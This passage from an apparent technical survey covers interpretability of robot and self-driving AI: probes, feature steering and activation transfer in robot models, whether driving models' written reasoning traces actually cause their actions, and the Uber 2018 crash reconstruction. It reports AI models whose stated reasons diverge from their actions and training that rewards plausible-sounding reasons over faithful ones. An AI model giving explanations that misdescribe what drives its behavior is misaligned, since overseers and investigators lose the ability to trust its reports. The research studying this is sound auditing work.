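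A sparse autoencoder can split a single quantity across several features, which makes the quantity harder to recognize. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that gives each feature three numbers instead of one. When the variant was applied to π0.5, one feature was active for both images of containers and words that name them. Another varied with the gripper's position in space, although π0.5 receives only joint angles.

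The same study tested whether editing features could change which object a robot picked up. The researchers told the robot to put one of two objects in a basket and edited two or three features at the position of the object's name. The robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it went for the other object in 53 trials and finished the task in 45.

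Features can also link a behavior to the training data. One feature was active when π0.5 recovered from a missed grasp, so the researchers found the moments in the training recordings that activated it. They trained a new copy of the model that did not learn from those moments, which made up about 1.4% of the data. The new copy still completed ordinary tasks, but when someone closed its gripper too early, it took at least four times as long to reopen the gripper. An investigator could use this method to find the demonstrations that taught a robot a dangerous habit. The Baxter robot's proof trees cannot be used to trace a habit this way because they leave out the examples behind its learned rules.

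### Same scene, different instruction

In Lu and colleagues' recordings, the arm always moved the object named in the instruction, so a probe could not distinguish the named object from the moved one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) created a conflict between the two in ten simulated scenes, each with six objects and its own standard instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They changed only the name of the object to pick up, replacing it with that of another object in the scene, such as the milk. The new object was visible, within the arm's reach and present in the training data.

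The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action" models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn from predicting video. With the standard instructions, all four completed at least 98% of these tasks. The table shows the results when the instruction named a different object. "Went for" means the arm clearly approached or tried to handle the object, and "completed" means it finished the task with that object.

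| Setting | Model | Went for new object | Completed with new object | Went for old object | Completed with old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
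| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots usually picked up an object nobody had asked for, and did so skillfully. The flaw resembles the one in Pong. If a scene always comes with the same request in training, a model can succeed there by recognizing the scene, and its score will not show whether it also uses the instruction.

Language still had some effect on the models. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as "Please inspect the purple lamp carefully". π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the same set of tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in another set where the scene reveals less about the task.

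The researchers then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to identify the requested object from the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. The probes were right essentially every time on examples left out of their training, so a probe could correctly identify milk as the requested object while the arm reached for the ketchup.

The probes' task was easy because the word "milk" had entered the network at the same positions the probes read. Their success shows that the network kept the word, but not that it connected the word to the milk carton in the image. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the arm picked up the tomato sauce both times. The attention from the object's name, which measures which parts of the image the network draws on at that position, also stayed on the tomato sauce.

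Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to π0.5's actions. The instruction contributed 26% to 28% in the LIBERO simulations and about 10% on the real robot. Most of the rest came from the images and the robot's position. After π0.5 was trained on these tasks, its activations at the instruction's words varied more with the scene and less with the requested object than before. These measurements fit the behavior, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the measurements establish its cause.

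The experiment also means that an inspector can conclude less from Lu and colleagues' display. They trained their probe for should-move-towards(bowl) on runs in which the instruction, the usual behavior and the actual movement all agreed, so the probe could have relied on any of the three. If the three differed, the display might show the requested object while the arm moved toward another.

### From readable information to causes

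A small example shows how a network can contain information that it does not use. Suppose a layer has two activations: $s$ represents the object that usually goes with the scene, and $g$ represents the object in the instruction. If the later layers compute the action as

$$a = 1 \times s + 0 \times g$$

then a probe can read $g$ perfectly, but no change to $g$ will ever affect the action. To find out whether information matters, researchers have to change it and see what the robot does.

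One way to inspect an end-to-end policy is to change its inputs and see how its actions change. Jiang and colleagues changed one word of the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and found that the word rarely determined the target. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) change the camera image instead. Their software repeatedly blurs random patches of the image and measures how much the predicted action changes each time. Patches that affect the action more get higher scores. If many of the highest scores fall on a wall or a shadow, the policy probably depends on something irrelevant to the task. They report that such policies cope less well with unfamiliar scenes.

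Researchers can also change the activations, as in steering. A fair test includes a random change of the same size, because almost any large disturbance can make a robot fail. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, went further and transferred activations from one task to another:

1. Record the activations while the robot completes task A.
2. Put the robot in a different scene and ask for task B.
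3. At each time step, overwrite activations in the chosen layers with those recorded during task A.
4. Check whether the robot's movements resemble task A or task B.

They did this in the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces motor commands. In a test of 1,968 episodes, the commands resembled task A 99.6% of the time by their measure. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

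The result also held on a real arm running π0.5. The arm was told to put a soft toy in a bowl, but when it was given activations recorded while it stacked blocks, it went for the blocks in all 26 trials. In the reverse direction, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Without the transferred activations, it never did the wrong task.

Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old location, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. The transferred activations therefore specified a location rather than an object. Without them, the arm found the moved object, so π0.5 does not normally ignore where things are. The researchers had overwritten the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which are so close to the output that the test partly replayed old motor commands.

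Changes to other parts of the models suggest that the vision-and-language part selects the goal and the action expert turns it into positions and movements. In SmolVLA, transferring activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while transferring them into the vision-and-language part mostly made it stall. When Grant and colleagues left out the instruction and edited the vision-and-language activations at the positions where its words would have been, four of five models chose the right goal again. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not restore the right choice.

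These findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. Grant and colleagues also found that probes could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy, even when the instruction had little effect on behavior. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. But editing the activations at the instruction's words can control a robot, and in one experiment it made a robot go for the wrong object in all 60 trials. Whether a model uses those activations probably depends on its training and on whether the scene already suggests a task. An auditor therefore has to test each VLA separately.

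### What an auditor can do today

A certifier could already use several of these methods. Swapping the objects named in instructions requires no access to the weights and could expose a serious flaw in an afternoon. Blurring parts of the image can show whether a policy depends on the background, and probes can monitor facts that someone has labeled in advance.

An investigator who has the weights and a complete log of the inputs can recompute the activations at the moment of an accident and test which changes would have prevented it. For a model like π0.5, the log would also need to include the random numbers the model uses to generate each set of commands. None of these studies measured whether an auditor could find a hidden fault with such tools, so the tools' practical value is uncertain.

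The tools also give a less complete account than a derivation. The blue-block derivation contains everything needed to reach its conclusion, but a list of active features may leave something out. At one layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' features accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations with the approximation built from those features, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Understanding every feature would therefore not fully explain how the original robot succeeded.

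Jin and colleagues think small errors pushed OpenVLA toward the wrong commands and then built up. The same test barely affected π0.5, whose success rates were above 95%, so a nearly complete description is possible for some models. But even a complete list of features does not show which ones mattered. Grant and colleagues removed features one at a time and found no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, probably because several features carried the same information.

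Features and vectors also lack fixed meanings. Häon and colleagues found that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another, and that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Jin and colleagues found two features in π0.5 that made the arm lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. In the Baxter's rules, "below" has the same definition every time because people defined it. Learned symbols like those in the driving models lack this advantage.

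These tools are least able to explain why a robot did not take a different action. Unlike the Baxter, a VLA has no executability conditions to check. An engineer can remove the ketchup, reword the request or edit some features, and then report which change made the arm reach for the milk. This evidence is useful, but the engineer has to guess which changes to try, and Barceló and colleagues' proofs suggest that no method can always quickly find the smallest change that works. Even a successful change may leave the reason unclear. If the arm takes the milk once the ketchup is gone, it may have started to use the instruction, or it may have reached for the next most familiar object.

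Some models generate answers to such questions in words, but those words are another output of the network, and researchers have to test whether they affect what the robot does.

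## Driving models that put their reasons into words

Some VLAs write a short text before they act, giving reasons for the action. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace. A passenger could read it as easily as the four-line derivation about the blue block, but an investigator would also need to know whether the written reasons caused the car's action.

### What Alpamayo writes

The best-studied examples are the Alpamayo models, which the chip maker NVIDIA develops for self-driving cars. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that receives camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, then plans about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, one for acceleration and one for the curvature of the path. In one published example, the model writes that the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction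 barriers".

NVIDIA calls this format a Chain of Causation. Each trace in the training data names a decision and its causes. The decisions come from a fixed list of seven for speed (such as yielding) and eight for steering (such as changing lanes). The causes can be anything visible that influenced the decision. NVIDIA wanted to avoid the vague advice it found in earlier datasets, such as telling the car to be cautious, and irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather.

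To write a trace for a recorded drive, an annotator first sees only the two seconds before a decision and marks its possible causes. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the car did. This order keeps annotators from explaining a decision by something that had not yet happened. NVIDIA collected about 700,000 labeled video segments this way, most of them labeled by models such as GPT-5. In every case, an observer worked out afterwards why the car had probably acted as it did. Alpamayo therefore learns to write what an observer would write about a drive, not to report its own computation.

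### How NVIDIA trains it

Training has three stages. The model first learns to output driving paths, then to imitate the labeled traces together with the paths that followed them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for good reasons, for paths that match those reasons, and for safe and smooth driving. Another AI model grades the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the reference trace. To check that the path matches the reasons, software translates the path into simple moves such as "gentle decelerate". The reward is 1 if these moves fit the model's reasons in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.

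NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version with half a billion weights:

| Training | Grade of reasons | Match between trace and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for reasons and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for its stated reasons, those reasons scored much higher but matched the model's driving less well. Someone who judged the model only by its reasons would have thought it had improved.

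NVIDIA says reasoning traces make decisions easier to interpret and could let software monitor the car as it drives. The traces also seem to improve driving. On difficult scenes, a model trained with them had about 12% less path error than one trained on paths alone.

But the design does not force the driving to depend on the trace. Kim, Son and colleagues explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) that the part of Alpamayo that plans the path draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's motion, so information can get from the cameras to the steering without passing through the words. They also estimated how much each unit of Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, matters for writing the trace and for planning the path. The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 of the language model, then diverged. When they kept only the units that mattered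 most for writing, the model still wrote traces but drove worse.

### Reasons that help and reasons that are true

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which reports the cause of the robot's decisions, from functional reasoning, which improves those decisions whether or not it reports their cause. NVIDIA's 12% improvement is evidence only that the reasoning is functional.

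Reasoning can help a robot even when people can't read it. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes a model that reasons in lists of numbers and never turns them into text. Its success rate on parts of tasks was 40% higher than π0.5's on one real robot and 26% higher on another.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning to see whether better driving comes with better reasons. An annotator used the camera image to judge whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

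If better reasons had caused the better driving, the newer version should have outperformed the older one mainly in scenes where its reasons had improved. Its steering did improve most reliably in those scenes, but it also often outperformed the older version where both gave equally poor reasons, and even where the older version gave better ones. When the two versions gave similar reasons, the gains in speed control were similar whether or not those reasons fit the scene.

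Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasons and driving inconclusive, which seems right with only 200 scenes split into six categories. The review is evidence that driving can improve without the reasons improving, but it does not show that the model chose any particular path for reasons other than those it gave. A trace that misdescribes a scene could still be what caused a bad path.

### Five checks from camera to path

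Foutter and colleagues then defined what a fully faithful trace would be. In their own driving model, the trace has three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision ($z_3$). If $o$ is what the car observes and $a$ is its path, the strictest kind of faithfulness requires

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

Each step depends only on the one before it, so the observation $o$ can influence the path only through the text. If someone changed the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right whatever its cameras showed. In an ordinary reasoning VLA, the last term is $p(a \mid z, o)$, so the observation can also affect the path directly.

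Testing this properly means changing traces and rerunning the model, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training target. They instead score whether the parts agree:

$$F = R(o, z_1)\, R(z_1, z_2)\, R(z_2, z_3)\, R(z_3, a)\, R(z_2, a)$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not, so a single failure makes the whole score 0. Their example is a car that finds a fallen tree across its lane and moves into the next one:

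| Check | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| Observation and description | A tree really is blocking the lane, and the next lane is clear |
| Description and justification | The blocked lane and the clear one are good grounds for moving over |
| Justification and decision | The decision is to change lanes |
| Decision and path | The path enters the next lane |
| Justification and path | The path goes around the tree |

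A perfect score is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is necessary because, if each part came only from the one before, a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. But suppose the car had learned to copy the vehicle ahead, which has just swerved. The car would change lanes, its trace would mention the tree, and all five checks would pass, although the car would have changed lanes even if the tree had not been there.

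### Removing the tree

The decisive test is to edit the tree out of the images and run the model again. If the tree was the reason for the lane change, the car should now go straight. If the car still changes lanes, the reason stated in the trace was false, however consistent the trace was.

Foutter and colleagues use the tree only as an illustration, but *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to real scenes. The researchers erased objects that the models' traces had given as reasons, including 157 for Alpamayo-1.5. The new traces never cited the missing object, but the paths did not always follow the new traces. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because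 of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such failures but does not count them.

Even if a model passes the test, its trace and path might both have changed because each responds separately to the image. To find out whether the words affect the driving, researchers have to keep the image the same and change the words.

### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues also replaced the decision in a reasoning trace with a different one and measured how far the path moved, beyond any movement caused by a paraphrase. Changing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, so the words had a real but limited effect.

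For two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION, the meaning of the trace mattered much less. Changing its content moved their paths by an average of 3% of the camera effect, compared with 16% for deleting the trace or replacing it with meaningless filler. Yet AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its trace in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. A trace can therefore closely match the driving even when its content has little influence on the path.

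Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This figure may understate how often the path matched the stated side, because the test used only the path's endpoint. A car that nudged right around a truck and then returned to its lane could count as a mismatch.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that words had a much stronger effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road, they repeatedly replaced its trace with one about a car ahead, and it traveled 20 meters less in about six seconds. They then put real obstacles in the simulated road and told the model, through its trace, that the road was clear:

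| Obstacle | Crashes with the false trace |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

With its own traces, the model stopped every time. The words seem to matter most when the obstacle is harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures are probably upper limits, because Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's artificial images, so it may have relied more on text.

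The same replacements affected Alpamayo-R1 a third to a fifth as much as Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning, though it also had a stronger language model and more training data. If they are right, rewarding a model when its trace matches its path can make the trace influence the driving more.

ORION's reasoning traces matched its driving better overall than Alpamayo's matched its own, but a match doesn't show that the model used the meaning of the traces to drive. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of an ORION trace that slowed the car, the shuffled version had the same effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed the car about twice as much as the original text.

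A false sentence in the trace can cause a crash if the trace controls the car. If the trace has no control over the car, an investigator cannot rely on it to explain a crash.

### Hazards that the car names but does not avoid

Even a correct trace may not lead to a safe action. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and parked cars into the car's path in real driving scenes. The two newest Alpamayo models mentioned the pedestrians in their traces but mostly failed to avoid them. Even in the best result for either model, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths were unsafe. The robots that reached for the ketchup when asked for milk also failed to act on information they contained.

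The traces did suggest another weakness. Alpamayo-1.5 described the inserted cars as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training had biased the models toward treating vehicles ahead as moving. Engineers can thus use a trace to help decide what to investigate, even if it does not reliably record the cause.

Other studies found a weak link between a model's words and its driving. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models questions such as whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Across models, the accuracy of the answers did not correlate with the accuracy of the planned paths.

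### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve their own model by rewarding the consistency that their score measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large vision-language model, labeled pairs of trace parts as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the pairs, depending on the check. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on these labels, then used its judgments as a reward alongside the accuracy of the path.

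They compared the result with the same driving model before reinforcement learning and with two other versions. One of these received a reward only for accurate paths, and the other for reasons that agreed with a reference trace, much as in NVIDIA's method. The table shows the share of about 20,000 German scenes that passed each check:

| Check | Before | Path reward | Reference-trace reward | Pinocchio reward |
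|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Overall | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues report these overall results as improvements in faithfulness of 4 and 18 percentage points over the two alternatives. The improvements came with a path error about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. But the score measures consistency, which they acknowledge does not guarantee faithfulness. Gemini also supplied both the labels used to train Pinocchio and the final scores, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

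A second test was more like the fallen-tree experiment. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then checked whether each model's trace and path were both appropriate to the hazard. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked.

Overall, the Pinocchio model responded correctly in only 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in only 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three, a difference so small that it could easily be chance.

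### Checking the action before it runs

A robot can also check its actions against its stated plan while it works. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, developed such a method for robot arms. In one of their examples, the written plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm's actions would grasp the cream cheese. Before the arm moves, their software takes three steps:

1. It has the VLA propose several sequences of actions for the same plan.
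2. It simulates the outcome of each one.
3. It has a vision-language model choose the sequence whose outcome best fits the plan, and the robot carries that one out.

The method needs no further training of the vision-language-action model (VLA). It raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. It suits models whose written plans are more reliable than their actions. On one set of familiar tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions.

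The check shows that an action fits the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan led the VLA to propose that action. The plan still helps determine what the robot does, because the software uses it to choose among the VLA's proposals. If the plan is wrong, the software will choose the action that best fits the wrong plan. The method also depends on good predictions, which would be harder to make on a busy road, where other drivers react to the car.

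### Why a derivation is different

The Baxter robot needs no similar test to show that its rules choose its actions, because its planner receives facts and rules but no camera images. An image can affect the choice of action only through the facts derived from it. If an engineer removed on(blue, orange) from the blue-block robot's facts and ran the planner again, the robot would reach straight for the orange block. The symbolic step is therefore guaranteed to meet Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, in which the action comes "through the trace rather than alongside it". A VLA, by contrast, may select its action through a computation separate from its trace.

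This holds only if the rules people inspect are the ones that make the decisions. It does not hold for rules extracted from a network that still makes the decisions, as with some of the Pong players. A language model's summary of a derivation would also need checking, however fluent it is.

The advantage also covers only the symbolic layer. Logic cannot guarantee that the facts it receives are correct, as the "red light" symbol that responded to pedestrians showed. It also cannot guarantee that the robot's movements will match its decisions. These systems therefore need Foutter and colleagues' first and last checks as much as Alpamayo does.

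Their results also suggest that logical rules would help least where traces most often go wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the decision already fit the justification in 95% of scenes, but the description fit the camera image in only 48%, and the path fit the decision in 60%. Replacing the written reasoning with rules would guarantee that the reasons produced the decision, which a consistency score can't guarantee, but the car would still need neural networks to recognize the tree and steer around it.

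## Reconstructing the 2018 Uber test-car crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions almost step by step. The NTSB's main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* adds technical detail.

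The car was a hybrid in a looser sense than the Baxter robot. Its perception software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Programmed rules then used the label to predict where the object would go, and limited how the car could respond. The NTSB describes these rules in prose, not as logical formulas, and does not say how the labeling software worked. Engineers had almost certainly trained that software on examples, as was normal in self-driving cars.

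### The last six seconds

NTSB investigators built a timeline from the labels, predictions and plans the car had recorded. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. All the labels after the first came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
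| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
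| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software first detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

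The car had already slowed slightly because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. Without a record of that plan, an investigator might have mistaken the slowdown for a reaction to Herzberg.

### Rules that investigators could name

One rule discarded an object's tracking history (its earlier positions) whenever its label changed. Software needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software used another rule to predict that anything labeled a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was moving toward the car's lane the whole time, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed this.

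The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assumed no goal for them, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labeling them as pedestrians. It also assumed no goal for objects labeled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The one-second delay, which Uber called action suppression, applied in emergencies. Uber had added it because false alarms might make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but got no alert when the delay began. If the car could not avoid the crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just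 to make the impact less severe.

These numbers help to show which rules mattered most. The car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at 5 m/s³ it needed $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. Even without the delay, it could have slowed by only about 8 mph within its limits ($\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6$ m/s). But if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have needed roughly 42 meters to stop and had about 50. The rules for predicting Herzberg's path therefore probably kept the car from stopping in time, while the delay kept it from hitting her more slowly.

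### Labels that nobody explained

The investigators could list the software's wrong labels but could not explain them. The NTSB writes that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This explains the wrong predictions of her path better than the wrong labels, since the NTSB also reports that the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. It also does not explain why the software labeled her a "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact and a "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

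An engineer with the labeling software and the recorded sensor data could have changed parts of the input and seen which changes altered the label, as researchers now do with VLAs. The NTSB does not report such a test, so its account of the crash stops at what the software perceived, as the Baxter's explanations do.

### What Uber changed

Because the rules were explicit, Uber could change them one by one. The NTSB describes the main changes to the software before road tests resumed in December 2018:

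| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| A new label erased an object's earlier positions | The software keeps the positions |
| The software held back braking for one second in an emergency | No delay |
| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Braking could increase by at most 5 m/s³ | At most 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off in self-driving mode | Both stay on |

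With the new limit, the car can reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Uber had switched off Volvo's systems partly because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and partly because the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and the new version included other changes. Because the new software labeled Herzberg correctly, the test does not show whether keeping her earlier positions would have saved her if the labels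 had still been wrong.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. However, it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph, so its original worry may still have been justified at 45 mph.

### Rules that Uber could have read earlier

Uber had developed the software, so its engineers could have read all these rules before the crash. Some technical changes were already planned, though the NTSB does not say which. The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the software's limitations, including its inability to predict the path of someone crossing the road outside an intersection.

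Uber's earlier test drives had given little warning of the flaw. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Someone reading the rules would have found the flaw only by imagining a pedestrian whose label kept changing and then working through several rules together. The capture-the-flag experiments also suggested that people who check rules tend to approve them.

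The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not a rule in the software. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a complete safety management system at Uber would have addressed all the safety risks in its testing. Readable rules made it possible to explain the software's behavior, but Uber also needed people responsible for looking for dangerous rules.

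### Why the investigators needed Uber

Uber supplied the data for the timeline and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Uber's chief of staff and a senior adviser from Volvo were members of the NTSB's vehicle automation group. Investigators checked the car's speed and other movements against Volvo's recorders, but for the labels and predicted paths they depended on Uber's records and its account of how the software worked.

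A simpler log, such as video alone, could have been misleading. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, so someone relying on it might have concluded that the car had almost no chance to stop. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

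### What regulators ask Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. Tesla says that version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving with a single end-to-end network. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, is investigating FSD's behavior in poor visibility and its alleged traffic violations.

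NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the visibility investigation, which identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The same day, NHTSA opened a second stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before FSD version 12, so not all the evidence concerns an end-to-end network.

NHTSA can already state part of the cause. Glare, dust and similar conditions impaired the cameras, and the software meant to detect this either missed it or warned the driver too late. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings describe what the system failed to do, whereas the Tempe investigators could also name rules that turned wrong labels into a wrong prediction.

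To learn more, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for crash logs, videos, and drawings of the path that FSD planned. It also asks for the logic that detects poor visibility, but many of the questions about this software are statistical:

- how many training and test examples included fog, glare or dust
- how often the software correctly or wrongly reported poor visibility
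- what score triggers a warning
- ten random training examples for each condition that triggers one

These answers could expose a badly chosen threshold or a shortage of foggy examples. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Uber added its one-second delay because of the same trade-off, but in a learned system that trade-off may be spread across thresholds and training data. NHTSA does not mention the driving network's weights in any of its requests, and an investigator would need them to rerun a crash and test its causes independently.

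In its investigation into traffic violations, NHTSA comes closer to asking why a car made a particular decision. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how FSD classified traffic lights and signs, whether it was right, and what it planned to do. This would resemble the Tempe timeline. But if a car correctly classified a red light and still drove through it, much as some robots reached for the ketchup when asked for milk, the timeline would not explain why. NHTSA also asks Tesla for the causes and the "failure mechanism".

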